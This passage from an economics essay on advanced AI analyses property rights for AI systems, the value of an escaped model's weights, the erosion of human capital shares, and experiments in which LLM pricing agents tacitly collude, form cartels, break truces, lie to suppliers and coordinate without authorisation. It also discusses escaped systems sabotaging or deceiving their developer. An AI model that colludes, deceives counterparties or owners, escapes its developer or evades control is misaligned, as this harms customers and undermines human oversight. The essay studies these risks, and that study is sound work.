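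Both sides also have to trust each other. If trade would eventually bring each side 10,000, it makes sense to trade as long as there is at least a one-in-six chance that the other side will too. If trade would bring only 6,000, that chance must be at least one in two. Salib and Goldstein think that granting the rights would itself signal that humans intend to trade.

One objection is that owning property would let AI systems build up the resources for an attack. Salib and Goldstein reply that even an AI that could win would have reason to attack only if it gained more that way than by trading, and that AIs would have to be very powerful before that was true. They would also make the rights conditional on AIs not using their wealth to become more dangerous, and would deny AIs any right to improve themselves, to copy themselves freely or to keep their activities private. A court could enforce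 these conditions only while humans, or AI systems on their side, were strong enough to back it. Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal does nothing about a system that could overpower humanity with almost no loss to itself.

Even if the proposal prevents war, people could end up with a small part of the gains. Salib and Goldstein give an example in which war would destroy 20 per cent of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning. Each side then expects 40 per cent from fighting and will accept any peaceful split that gives it more. But if war would destroy only 5 per cent and the AIs had a 95 per cent chance of winning, they would expect about 90 per cent from fighting and humans about 5. A peaceful split could then leave humans with about 5 to 10 per cent.

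The rights would also take income from developers. A system that can own property and choose its customers has no obvious reason to hand its developer the $55. The developer might demand repayment of the training cost as a debt, as Hanson suggests for machine workers in general. But if it could collect no more than that, it would have little reason to risk $1 billion on a system that might fail.

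### What an escaped system could sell

A system that escaped from its developer would have no money, but it would carry a copy of its own trained parameters. Xu and Shulman (2021), in *Rogue AGI Embodies Valuable Intellectual Property*, ask what that copy would be worth. In their example, a company called Alpha spends $1 trillion training an AI called Alice, and a copy of Alice escapes.

Alpha has between a hundred and a million times as many other resources as Alice, the escaped copy, so she seems to have little chance of competing with it. Xu and Shulman compare her to an employee with $100 million who leaves a trillion-dollar hedge fund to compete with it. They say he would need 13 years to catch up if he grew twice as fast, which is true if his money doubles every year relative to the fund's. A commenter, Hoagy, pointed out that it would take nearly two centuries if he earned 10 per cent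 a year and the fund earned 5.

But the employee also knows the fund's trading strategies. That knowledge may be worth closer to 10 per cent of the fund's value than to 0.01 per cent, and other funds might pay him for it. Alice is in a similar position, because much of what investors expect Alpha to earn depends on her parameters.

Suppose Alice offers them to a rival company called Beta. Xu and Shulman assume that a monopoly on Alice would be worth one to three times what she cost to train, that a second seller would halve total profits, and that Beta would win 10 to 50 per cent of the market. Alice is then worth at least $50 billion to Beta. They put the top of the range at $1.5 trillion, but that figure leaves out the halving, and their assumptions actually give $750 billion.

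The price is only part of the market's value because Beta would have to share customers with Alpha. Some customers would stay with Alpha out of habit, some would distrust an escaped AI, and the law might treat Alice's parameters as stolen goods. But the market could be enormous. Xu and Shulman argue that if investors expect powerful AI, they will spend heavily on it early, bidding up chip prices and researchers' pay until training a leading model returns perhaps three times its cost rather than thirty. Models like Alice would then account for a moderate fraction of the world's wealth, and the copy she carries would be worth a substantial part of that.

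Ben Pace, another commenter, doubted that a second seller would only halve the profits, because two sellers can keep undercutting each other down to cost. The effect on profits depends on how the sellers compete. In the earlier Cournot example, where the elasticity of demand is 3, a second seller reduces combined profits by only about a fifth. In Bertrand's model, a second seller eliminates profits, so Beta would pay nothing for the chance to enter. Alice could also sell to more companies, and Beta would offer less if it expected her to.

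Alice would also have trouble getting paid, because under current law she can't enforce a contract. Beta could take the parameters and refuse to pay. Her main protection is that Beta would be running a system that had already escaped from one company. Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes about how AI might take over, argued in reply to Xu and Shulman that Alice keeps control of her intellectual property because she decides what her parameters do. The copy still at Alpha might also refuse to work properly or quietly undermine the company's plans.

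Kokotajlo and another commenter, Donald Hobson, thought wealth was the wrong thing to measure. A system with very little money could sabotage a rich company, steal from it or trick it into spending its money on the system's goals. Kokotajlo compared Alice to conquerors like Cortés and Pizarro, who defeated far larger and richer societies. On this view, the sale price is a poor guide to how dangerous an escaped system would be. If Alice stuck to selling, Alpha would lose, Alice and Beta would share some of the profits, and customers would gain from having a second seller.

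### Whether human owners keep their share

This matters less to people if they own the economy's capital and can live off it. In Hanson's growth model, people become rich even as wages collapse, as long as they keep a fixed share of capital and the law protects it. AI systems could take that share by force, or it could shrink gradually through ordinary business.

*Biological humans and the rising tide of AI*, a short reply to Hanson, argues that force is likely even if no single system pulls ahead. Farmers did not buy land from nomads but drove them off it, and English landowners enclosed the commons by force. In each case the new use of the land was so much more productive that the old users' rights didn't hold. (Many of the English enclosures went through Acts of Parliament, so the law itself can be the means of taking.)

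Hanson answers that AI systems would hesitate to rob humans because they might then start robbing one another. One reply is that they would gain much less from robbing one another, because they all use resources about equally well and can share improvements, so they could agree to rob only humans. People today let retired people keep wealth that others could use more productively, but most workers expect to retire one day, whereas AI systems don't expect to become human.

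Owners can fall behind even if nobody takes their property. Before the Industrial Revolution, landowners held most of Europe's capital and dominated its politics. Within a century or two, industrialists had overtaken them, often peacefully, even though landowners had seemed well placed to profit from the huge investments that factories and railways needed. Landowners knew what a field would yield but not what a factory on the same site could earn, so they couldn't charge the factory's owner the most he would have paid. New firms produced much of the growth, and many funded their expansion from their own profits, so they didn't need landowners' money.

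People who own today's companies could also lose out. Index funds buy shares in publicly traded firms, but a firm run by AI systems might grow very large without ever selling shares to the public. Owners also know less than managers about what happens inside a firm. If the managers are AI systems that work faster than any shareholder can follow, people could lose practical control long before they lose legal ownership.

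How fast the human share shrinks depends on how much of the return on human-owned capital goes to AI systems. Suppose humans own everything at first, AI systems keep a fixed fraction of that return, and both reinvest all they receive. The last two columns assume Hanson's doubling time of 18 months.

| Part of the return that AI systems keep | Doublings until humans own half | Years | Human wealth by then |
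|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 207 | Beyond any plausible physical limit |
| 10% | 13.5 | 20 | About 5,800 times the starting level |
| 50% | 2.4 | 3.6 | About 2.7 times the starting level |

A leak of 1 per cent is almost harmless, because growth would reach physical limits long before humans lost their majority. With a leak of 10 per cent, humans would lose half of everything within a generation, although they would be extremely rich by then.

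Agency rent is one such leak. The 10 per cent row describes a system that keeps $10 of the $100 return each review earns for the owner. Legal property rights for AI systems would create another leak, though the systems might still hold wealth in secret without them. Human spending also reduces the human share once AI systems own a good deal. If people live on a tenth of their returns while AI systems reinvest everything, human wealth grows 1.9-fold each time AI wealth doubles. This hardly changes the shares while AI systems own very little, but if each side owns half, the human share falls to about a third in the next 20 years, even with no further leak.

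Competition between AI systems would slow their accumulation of wealth. If anyone can copy a system and run it honestly for $5, the system earns nothing it could save. The share of the gains that humans lose therefore depends on how many systems face a rival whose price quotes the systems' owners can trust.

Whether losing a share of wealth to AI systems would hurt people depends on what they want to buy. Someone whose wealth has grown 5,800-fold can afford far more of anything that AI makes cheap to produce. But the supply of land hardly grows, so if AI systems own half of all wealth and want land for data centres and solar panels, they can outbid many people for it.

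## Experiments: AI agents that bargain and set prices

Getting a second quote protects a customer only if the two sellers really compete. To test whether AI sellers do, researchers since late 2023 have had large language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, set prices and bargain.

### Two GPT-4 sellers

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, set up a simulated market with two firms. The firms sell similar but not identical products that cost $1 each to make, and each firm has an AI agent that sets its price in each of 300 periods. After every period, each agent sees both prices and its own sales and profit, but it doesn't know the formula that turns prices into sales. It can leave notes for itself but can't send messages to the other agent, and nobody tells it that its competitor is also an AI system. Its instructions are to maximise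 the user's long-run profit.

We can judge how competitive the result is against two benchmarks. In the Nash equilibrium, where each firm maximizes its current-period profit given the other's price, both charge $1.47 and make $22.29. That price is above the $1 cost because the products differ, so a firm that charges slightly more than its rival doesn't lose all its customers. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge $1.92 and make $33.75 from each.

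Fish and colleagues ran the market 21 times with each of two prompts, using GPT-4 for both firms. One prompt repeated the profit goal and warned the agent not to undermine profitability. The other encouraged risky experiments and pointed out that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. Prices ended above $1.47 with both prompts. In the last 50 periods, they averaged $1.69 with the undercutting prompt, a little under halfway from $1.47 to the monopoly price. With the profitability prompt, prices were much higher, sometimes above $1.92, and profits came close to the monopoly level.

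In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-5.2, running the profitability prompt 21 times. The average price was $1.79 and the median $1.72. They describe prices and profits as about halfway between the benchmarks, but the average price is 70 per cent of the way to monopoly and the average profit of $27.19 only 43 per cent. Two firms that both charged $1.79 throughout would have made about $32.50 each, so some of the agents' prices must have been high or uneven enough to reduce their own profits. GPT-5.2 captured less of the possible monopoly profit than GPT-4 had with the same prompt.

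### What the higher price costs customers

The simulated market has 100 potential customers in each period. If both firms charge $p$, each sells

$$q = \frac{100\,x}{2x + 1}, \qquad x = e^{(2-p)/0.25}$$

In the exponent, 2 is the product's quality and 0.25 measures how much customers' tastes differ. The 1 in the denominator represents the option of buying nothing. For this kind of demand, the standard formula for consumer surplus is $25 \ln(2x + 1)$.

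At GPT-5.2's median price of $1.72, $x$ is about 3.06 and each firm sells 43 units. With a margin of 72 cents per unit, the two firms together earn $61.90, and customers keep $49.10. The table, which rounds prices to the cent, compares these results with the benchmarks.

| Price both firms charge | Customers keep | The two firms keep | Total surplus | Customers' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.00 (cost) | $117.60 | $0 | $117.60 | 100% |
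| $1.47 (competitive benchmark) | $71.50 | $44.60 | $116.10 | 62% |
| $1.72 (GPT-5.2's median) | $49.10 | $61.90 | $111.00 | 44% |
| $1.92 (monopoly) | $32.70 | $67.50 | $100.20 | 33% |

Raising the price from the competitive benchmark to $1.72 costs customers $22.40 a period. The firms gain $17.30 of that, and the other $5.10 is a deadweight loss. Customers keep most of the surplus at the competitive price, but a rise of only 17 per cent gives most of it to the firms.

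### Why the agents held back

The GPT-4 agents behaved somewhat like the sellers in the theory of tacit collusion, who keep prices high for fear of a price war. On average, when one agent lowered or raised its price, its competitor then did the same, and this response faded over several periods.

Fish and colleagues also searched the agents' written plans for signs of avoiding price wars. Only 239 of 88,419 sentences mention a price war, and 221 of those are closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such sentences affected prices, the researchers rewound finished runs and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set a substantially higher price. In 4,032 similar trials, sentences about undercutting lowered the price by an average of 3.8 cents. The agents' notes therefore influence the prices they set, but sentences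 about avoiding price wars are so rare that they probably explain only part of the high prices.

An owner has some reason to choose an agent that undercuts. When one firm used the profitability prompt and the other used the undercutting prompt, both charged more than the competitive benchmark, but the undercutting firm charged less than its rival and earned more profit. If owners compare results and switch to the undercutting prompt, the highest prices won't last. But prices would then resemble those in the runs where both firms used that prompt, which still averaged $1.69.

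AI buyers can also keep their bids low. Fish and colleagues had two GPT-4 agents bid repeatedly for an item worth the same amount to both. The highest bidder won and paid its own bid, so under full competition both would bid the item's full value and gain nothing. In 12 runs with a prompt that stressed the benefit of low bids, each agent made an average profit of 11.5 per cent of the item's value, or 23 per cent between them. In another 12 runs with a prompt that stressed the benefit of winning, each made 0.6 per cent. Developers competing for scarce compute would be in a similar auction. If their agents bid low in the same way, the owner of the compute would not collect the whole scarcity rent.

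Sellers can also avoid competing by specialising. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) put AI-run firms in a market with several products, where each firm chose how much of each product to supply. According to *Institutional AI* (2026), which tries to replicate that experiment, firms whose agents could remember earlier rounds divided the products between them without communicating. If two AI developers did the same, one might sell contract reviews and the other code, leaving buyers of each product with only one seller.

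### Other models and other instructions

Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the comparison of the two prompts with DeepSeek-V3.1, a model from a Chinese developer. The profitability prompt again led to significantly higher prices and profits, but they were further from monopoly levels than GPT-4's. The tendency to price above the competitive level is therefore not limited to OpenAI's models, though its strength varies.

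Some pairs of agents don't sustain high prices. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), pairs of equally patient agents running DeepSeek-R1 raised prices by 22 per cent, and pairs running a closed-source model by 57 per cent. Mixing different kinds of agents weakened the effect, but a difference in model size alone did not. In one run, an agent with 14 billion parameters and one with 32 billion settled into stable prices by period 445. Sellers with a capability gap of that size therefore won't necessarily compete.

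The patient agents were told to value a dollar in the next period at 95 cents, well above the 49 cents that two sellers needed in the contract-review example. Short-sighted agents running the closed-source model charged 29 per cent less than the competitive benchmark. Fish and colleagues found no such effect when they told GPT-4 agents that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit. The average price over 12 runs was $1.685, compared with $1.689 without the instruction, and the agents' notes mentioned price wars more often. This instruction was vague and much weaker than one to ignore the future, which may explain part of the difference.

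Telling agents not to collude can work very well. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, such an instruction brought prices down to between $1.03 and $1.05, close to marginal cost and below even the competitive benchmark. Garra's warning also lowered prices, but they stayed above the benchmark. When Garra subtracted expected legal damages from the agents' profits, prices moved closer to the competitive level and no longer differed significantly between the two prompts. A regulator can't rely on sellers to include the warning, because a seller that profits from high prices can leave it out. Damages don't depend on the seller's goodwill, but a court would first have to establish the competitive price, which Garra already knew in the simulation.

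### Vending machines with email

The agents in these markets could not propose deals to each other. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, has built a simulation in which agents can. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year and tries to finish with as much money as possible. In the arena version, several models run machines at the same location. They can email each other under pseudonyms (Vending Times, *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition*, 2026).

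Reece (2026), quoting a TechCrunch report, describes a game in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and the Chinese model Kimi K3 sold bottles that cost each of them $1.50. Sol proposed that none of them sell for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14. It gave up one cent of a 65-cent margin to become the cheapest seller, as a seller in Bertrand's model would.

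The agents colluded readily but often broke their deals, which is partly good news for customers. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Opus 5 broke 11 truces, GPT-5.6 Sol two and Kimi K3 one. Opus 5 at one point identified that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, an American competition law, but later moved towards similar arrangements. The number of truces doesn't show how much the schemes raised average prices, because a truce that lasts one day does far less harm than one that lasts months.

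Successive Claude models have differed in how readily they form cartels, with no steady trend. In February 2026 Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had formed one. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 still joined cartels, but less than its predecessors. The next model, Claude Fable 5, formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*. In the arena against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, it was the only model to initiate collusion. Opus 5 then proposed or joined cartels in all six of its arena games.

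Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). The other two models tested did not collude either. A change in one developer's model can therefore end price-fixing within a few months. This makes it hard to extrapolate from today's models to a superintelligent system, because whether a model colludes seems to depend at least as much on its training as on its capability.

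In the four games between these three models, GPT-6 Sol finished with an average of $10,530, Opus 5.5 with $8,094 and Grok 4.7 with $7,930. On average, the three made about 22 per cent less than when each ran a business alone. Some of that loss may have gone to customers as lower prices, but some may reflect three machines sharing one location. The arena has no calculated competitive or monopoly price to compare the result with, unlike the market that Fish and colleagues built.

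An owner that forbids its agents from sending emails can't be sure they will obey. METR reported in August 2026 that many AI agents in a test had coordinated with each other without authorisation.

### When a stronger model bargains with a weaker one

The vending agents also had to bargain with suppliers, and some gained by lying. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 a can for soda. It told another supplier that it was paying $1.00, a price its current supplier had refused, and the new supplier matched it. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it invented the number. By that standard, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 also lied to suppliers. These agents misstated their costs on their owner's behalf, whereas a system that inflates its costs to collect an agency rent deceives its owner.

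The suppliers were simulated, so nobody lost real money. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested bargaining with real goods. In December 2025, 69 employees each received a $100 budget and told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell and at what prices. Claude agents then advertised the items and haggled over them on Slack, a workplace messaging system, without consulting the employees again.

Anthropic ran the market four times. In two runs, everyone's agent was Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. The agents made 782 deals in all, including 186 in the one run whose deals employees carried out.

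Anthropic compared prices for the same item across runs to separate the effect of the model from the quality of the goods. An Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. An item cost about $5 more when Opus sold it to Haiku than when Haiku sold it to Opus, a quarter of the average price of $20.05. Opus users also completed about two more deals each than Haiku users. Anthropic cautions that the estimates cover only completed deals, so they could overstate the price effects if Opus was better at finding promising trades.

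Prices alone do not show how the two sides divided the surplus. If $m$ is the least a seller would accept and $v$ the most a buyer would pay, a deal at price $P$ gives the seller a share of

$$\frac{P - m}{v - m}$$

In one case a broken folding bike went for $65 with an Opus seller and $38 with a Haiku seller, although the owner and the buyer were the same people. Suppose the owner would have accepted $30 and the buyer would have paid up to $80. The seller's share of the $50 surplus was then 70 per cent with Opus and 16 per cent with Haiku. If the buyer would have paid $130, the shares were only 35 and 8 per cent. (Anthropic calculated something similar for its sellers, the share of the gap between minimum and asking price that each agent obtained. This isn't a share of the surplus, because the asking price may be above or below what the buyer would pay.)

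The average effect was much smaller than the $27 difference on the bike. A stronger model got better terms, but the results don't show that it took most of the gains from a typical trade. Anthropic compares its findings with those of Zhu, Sun and colleagues, who reached similar conclusions about model size in *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025). In their experiment, one AI agent acts as the buyer of a real consumer product and another as the seller, and they negotiate a price.

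The people with the weaker model mostly didn't notice. On a fairness scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Haiku's deals 4.06 and Opus's 4.05. Twenty-eight people had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other. Without knowing which was which, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results. That difference could easily be chance, but a group of 28 is too small to rule out a moderate preference. At least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the difference to be statistically significant by the usual standard.

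It makes sense that people would miss the difference, because outside an experiment they can't sell the same bike to the same buyer twice and compare the prices. The owner would see that the bike sold for $38, above the $30 minimum, but wouldn't see the $65 that a better agent would have got.

Telling an agent to bargain harder didn't make up for a weaker model. Sellers who asked for aggressive tactics got about $6 more per item, but nearly all of that came from their higher asking prices, and Anthropic found no significant effect after adjusting for them. Buyers who asked for aggressive tactics didn't pay less either. In the pricing experiments, by contrast, a few lines of instructions changed profits a great deal.

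### Buyers who can look elsewhere

In the market that Fish and colleagues built, customers could switch between two sellers or buy nothing, but no third firm could enter to profit from the high prices. When Garra added what he calls an active random entrant, prices under both prompts fell below the competitive benchmark for the larger market. This was the most effective of his three remedies. Entry is harder when a newcomer must first spend $1 billion on training, so the result applies more to firms that use AI to sell drinks than to the developers of leading models.

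Customers may also use AI agents to shop for them. An agent could compare every seller, which would make undercutting more profitable, but it might also have weaknesses that sellers can exploit. *Institutional AI* cites work by Affonso (2026) in which a platform and its sellers each learn, without any agreement, to exploit the biases of AI shopping agents. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) provides a simulated market for studying such problems. Its agents search for businesses, ask questions, negotiate and pay, so researchers can measure how much of a customer's loss comes from poor search and how much from poor bargaining.

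Some evidence also comes from real markets. Fish and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Adams and others, which found that markups grew faster at firms that had adopted AI pricing. But these firms may differ from non-adopters in other ways, and a firm can raise its markup without colluding by learning what each customer will pay.

None of the agents in these experiments was close to superintelligent. Haiku and Opus came from the same developer and generation, so the gap between them is weak evidence of how large the gap would be between a person and a superintelligent system. Still, if the buyer of the bike won't pay more than $80 and can walk away, even a perfect bargainer gets only $15 more than Opus did. A superintelligent seller could get more than $80 only by convincing the buyer that the bike was worth more.

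## Observation: how hard AI developers compete on price and quality

The developers of these models also face buyers who can buy elsewhere. Most developers sell through an API, which lets a customer's software send requests to a model, and charge by the token, a chunk of text that is usually a word or part of one. They publish their prices, so researchers can track how fast prices fall, but estimates range from 7 per cent a year to more than 90 per cent.

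### The price of a fixed capability

*The plunging price of thought* (Emberson and Roodman, 2026), a report for the research institute Epoch AI, tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given test score with an AI model. One example is a score of 75 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology at PhD level. On five tests covering mathematics, science and games of skill, the cost has fallen by about 47 per cent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year.

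Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, give a more dramatic example. In early 2025 an OpenAI model needed 30 cents a question to score 75 per cent. Under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004, which Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, describes as a roughly 725-fold decline. At the average rate the cost would have fallen only about 45-fold in 18 months, so this case is far from typical. (Roodman and Bye call the earlier model o3 and date it to 31 January 2025. OpenAI released the smaller o3-mini that day, and o3 itself in April.)

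The decline also seems to slow down. According to DonanımHaber's *Yapay zeka, neredeyse tarihteki tüm teknolojilerden daha hızlı ucuzluyor*, a Turkish summary of the Epoch report, costs fell by 66 per cent a quarter at first but by only 32 per cent a quarter two years later. Over a year, the first rate would reduce costs 75-fold and the second just under fivefold.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, also measure the cost of a whole test. They multiply the tokens each model used by the lowest price anyone charged for that model at the time, and drop any model that an earlier one beat on both score and cost. They then fit

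$$\log(\text{cost}) = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{logit}(\text{score}) + \beta_2 t$$

where $t$ is time and the logit stretches the scale near 0 and 100 per cent, where further gains are harder. $\beta_2$ gives the speed at which the cost of a given score changes. From April 2024 to November 2025 the cost fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7-fold on a mathematics test. On a programming test the estimate was 4.7-fold, but it rests on 13 data points and is consistent with anything from a rise of about half to a 32-fold fall.

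*A Quality-Adjusted Price Index for AI Services* (Zhu, 2026) combines 21,024 list prices with capability ratings estimated from many tests. It covers every model Zhu could rate, not only the best bargains. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token for a given level of capability fell by about 40 per cent a year, with a 95 per cent interval of 10 to 59 per cent. The prices of individual models fell by only 7 per cent a year.

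| What the researchers priced | Period | What $100 of it costs a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest way to reach a fixed score (Emberson and Roodman) | 2023–2026 | $8 |
| A fixed score in mathematics, best-value models (Gundlach and colleagues) | 2024–2025 | $9 |
| A fixed score in science, best-value models (Gundlach and colleagues) | 2024–2025 | $19 |
| A token of fixed capability, all rated models (Zhu) | 2025–2026 | $60 |
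| A token from the same model (Zhu) | 2025–2026 | $93 |

The last two rows show that for most of this period developers competed by launching better models at about the same price, and seldom cut the price of a model already on sale. Customers therefore gained only if they switched to the new model. Half of the decline in Zhu's index came in two months, February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered his data. The index did not fall from January to July 2026, although his estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate decline.

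### Tokens and finished tasks

A customer wants a finished contract review and doesn't care how many tokens it takes. Suppose an old model costs $10 per million tokens and uses 500,000 of them on a review, which comes to $5. A new model costs $20 per million but uses only 100,000, which comes to $2. The review is 60 per cent cheaper even though the price per token has doubled.

The difference can also go the other way, because models that reason at length before answering use many more tokens. Gundlach and colleagues give this as one reason their estimates are lower than earlier ones based on token prices alone.

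Epoch's figure is also higher than Zhu's because it follows the cheapest option, but that probably explains only a small part of the gap. When Zhu tracked the cheapest token from any model above a fixed capability, its price fell by 37 or 57 per cent a year, depending on the threshold, compared with 92 per cent for Epoch's 13-fold fall. Much of the rest could come from models that need fewer tokens per question, but Zhu's data can't show whether it does. His token counts come from a single measurement in the summer of 2026 and cover only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch's list of cheapest options. His estimates of the price of a completed task are compatible with either a rise or a fall.

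The tests may overstate the trend. Xataka's *La Ley de Moore se queda corta* cites Epoch's own warning that developers can tune models to do well on particular tests without improving them as much on real work.

Customers who always buy the best model have not seen their costs fall. In data from Gundlach and colleagues, the cost of running the record-holding model on a test rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, because the best models got bigger and reasoned for longer. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that costs per task have risen because models now complete longer tasks, not because they have become more expensive relative to people. It estimates that on tasks leading models complete successfully half the time, they cost roughly 3 per cent as much as a human.

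At that success rate a customer needs two attempts on average, so each success costs about 6 per cent of the human price, or $3.60 for the $60 contract review, plus the cost of checking. A seller with no rivals would normally charge much closer to $60. The low price suggests that competition is keeping prices down, although a seller with no rivals might also charge little at first if customers still doubted the product.

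### How long a lead lasts

OpenAI's GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year after its release in March 2023, according to Epoch AI. Between February 2024 and June 2026, the lead changed 17 times. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the median leader stayed on top for about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 held the lead longest in that period, for a little over three months.

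These figures are good evidence that no model stays ahead for long. They are weaker evidence about companies, because a model can lose first place to a newer one from the same developer. The index also ranks a model first however small its lead, so some of the changes may have made no difference to customers.

In June 2026, researchers told the Wall Street Journal that the best closed models were four to six months ahead of open-weight models (*The AI Price War Is Here*, reprinted by Hindustan Times, 2026). Epoch AI compares countries and finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, and never by less than four. Epoch also estimates that the best open models that fit on a home computer's graphics card are a year or less behind the best models overall. A developer that relies on one level of capability will therefore soon compete with equally capable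 open models that anyone can run.

Tabarrok thinks this threat is smaller than it looks, because the leading developers also keep reducing the cost of what their models could already do. For example, OpenAI made GPT-5.6 Luna, the model in the 725-fold example. An open-weight model that matches last year's best system therefore also has to match this year's price for that level of performance. Open-weight models could do this in November 2025, when Gundlach and colleagues' data show that they made up most of the cheap and mid-priced options on the science exam. Closed models had the highest scores.

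### Why a short lead can still command a large premium

In June 2026 a token from Anthropic's Fable 5 cost more than 50 times as much as one from DeepSeek's V4 Pro, an open-weight model from China. A price gap this large is compatible with a lead of only a few months, because the premium a customer will pay depends on how much better the leader's work is for her, as with the $10 quality gap in the contract example. The length of the lead affects only how many times the leader can charge that premium.

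Suppose reviewing a contract costs 10 cents with the cheap model and $5 with the best one. If missing a bad clause would cost the customer $1,000, the extra $4.90 is worth paying as long as the better model lowers the chance of missing one by at least half a percentage point. It can therefore make sense for a customer to pay 50 times as much for a slightly better model when mistakes are expensive.

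A developer that regains the lead every few months can also charge a premium for each new model, though only briefly. It has to pay to train each one, so frequent changes of leader can coincide with high prices for the newest model and low profits overall.

Customers can avoid most of the premium by using the best model only where they need it. Detail, a startup that finds bugs in software, moved 90 per cent of its work from Claude and Google's Gemini to custom models and GLM, a Chinese model family. If the tasks it moved had cost as much on average as the rest, and the new models cost a fiftieth as much, its bill would fall by about 88 per cent. Its old suppliers would keep it as a customer but lose 90 per cent of their revenue from it. Other firms use software that sends each request to the cheapest adequate model, which executives told the Journal saves up to 95 per cent on some work.

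Developers have responded by cutting prices where they have the most competition. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*, from August 2026, found that prices at three leading companies kept falling for cheap and mid-range models, while flagship prices held steady or fell more slowly. A single OpenAI announcement widened the price ratio between its most expensive and cheapest models from 5-to-1 to 25-to-1.

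### How customers respond to price

OpenRouter is a marketplace that gives software developers access to hundreds of models through one connection. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens that passed through it, found that models priced 10 per cent lower were used only 0.5 to 0.7 per cent more. It concludes that demand is not very sensitive to price and that closed models keep pricing power in important applications.

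The trendline doesn't show what would happen if one developer cut the price of one model. It compares different models, and expensive models tend to be better, which attracts customers despite the price. Taken literally, the figure would mean an elasticity of about 0.06. A seller facing an elasticity below 1 can always earn more by raising its price, because it loses proportionally fewer sales than it gains in revenue per sale, so if the figure were right, no developer would ever offer a discount. Developers rarely cut a model's price before the summer of 2026, so there were few opportunities to observe the effect directly.

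In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin, Tadelis and Peng (2025) studied usage data from OpenRouter and Microsoft's Azure cloud. According to Zhu, they found that models of comparable capability sold at widely different prices. If customers saw these models as identical and always chose the cheapest, the expensive ones wouldn't sell. Some customers must care about things that tests don't measure, such as speed or reliability, or think that shopping around isn't worth the effort.

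Fradkin also found in *Demand for LLMs* (2025) that new models gain users quickly, some mainly by taking them from competitors and others mainly by attracting new demand. Many applications use several models at once, which economists call multihoming. His data probably understate how common this is, because OpenRouter lists only the 20 applications that use each model most.

A customer that already uses two models can shift work between them without signing up with a new supplier. This makes it easier for a developer to win sales from a rival but harder to keep them. OpenRouter is designed to make switching easy, so its users probably switch more readily than an office worker with a single chatbot subscription.

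### The price war of 2026

Cheap open-weight models put pressure on prices in the spring. On Vercel, a platform for software developers, DeepSeek's share of AI use rose from 1 per cent in April to 17 per cent in May. Lindy, which sells an AI assistant for email and calendars, found that DeepSeek's V4 did these jobs as well as Anthropic's Sonnet at a tenth of the cost. Lindy saved millions of dollars by switching, though it kept a more advanced Anthropic model for its own coding.

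On 12 June the Journal declared that a price war had begun and reported that OpenAI was considering drastic price cuts, ahead of similar cuts it expected from Anthropic. An Anthropic spokesman responded that companies increasingly look at the price per task rather than per token. Price per task is a fair measure, but to match the cost of DeepSeek's V4 Pro, Anthropic's Fable 5 would have to finish the same task with less than a fiftieth of the tokens V4 Pro uses.

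Anthropic and OpenAI launched cheaper models within hours of each other on 22 September. Forlini and Nolan (2026) report in *What AI slowdown?* that Anthropic said its Claude Opus 5.5 matched its flagship Fable 5.1 and cost about 40 per cent less to run than the two-month-old Opus 5. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, everyday versions of its flagship, at half the promotional price it was then charging for GPT-5.6.

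Xataka reports that Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million tokens a customer sends and $20 per million the model generates. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol reportedly costs $2 and $10 for the same amounts. Forlini and Nolan's comparison of the two announcements confirms that OpenAI's prices were lower, but doesn't show which model is cheaper for a given task, because the two may use different numbers of tokens.

List prices were only part of the contest by October. Parekh (2026), in *Anthropic's Margin, OpenAI's Opportunity*, relays a report by The Information on customers that OpenAI had been courting:

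| Customer | What OpenAI offered | What the customer did |
|---|---|---|
| Rippling (personnel software) | A lower cost | OpenAI's share of its coding work rose from 16 to 52 per cent between May and October, and Anthropic's fell from 57 to 18 |
| Replit (coding app) | More than 30 per cent off a contract worth over $100 million a year | Moved most of its AI spending from Anthropic |
| DataCamp | 40 per cent off if it also used OpenAI's coding tool, Codex | Had not announced a move |
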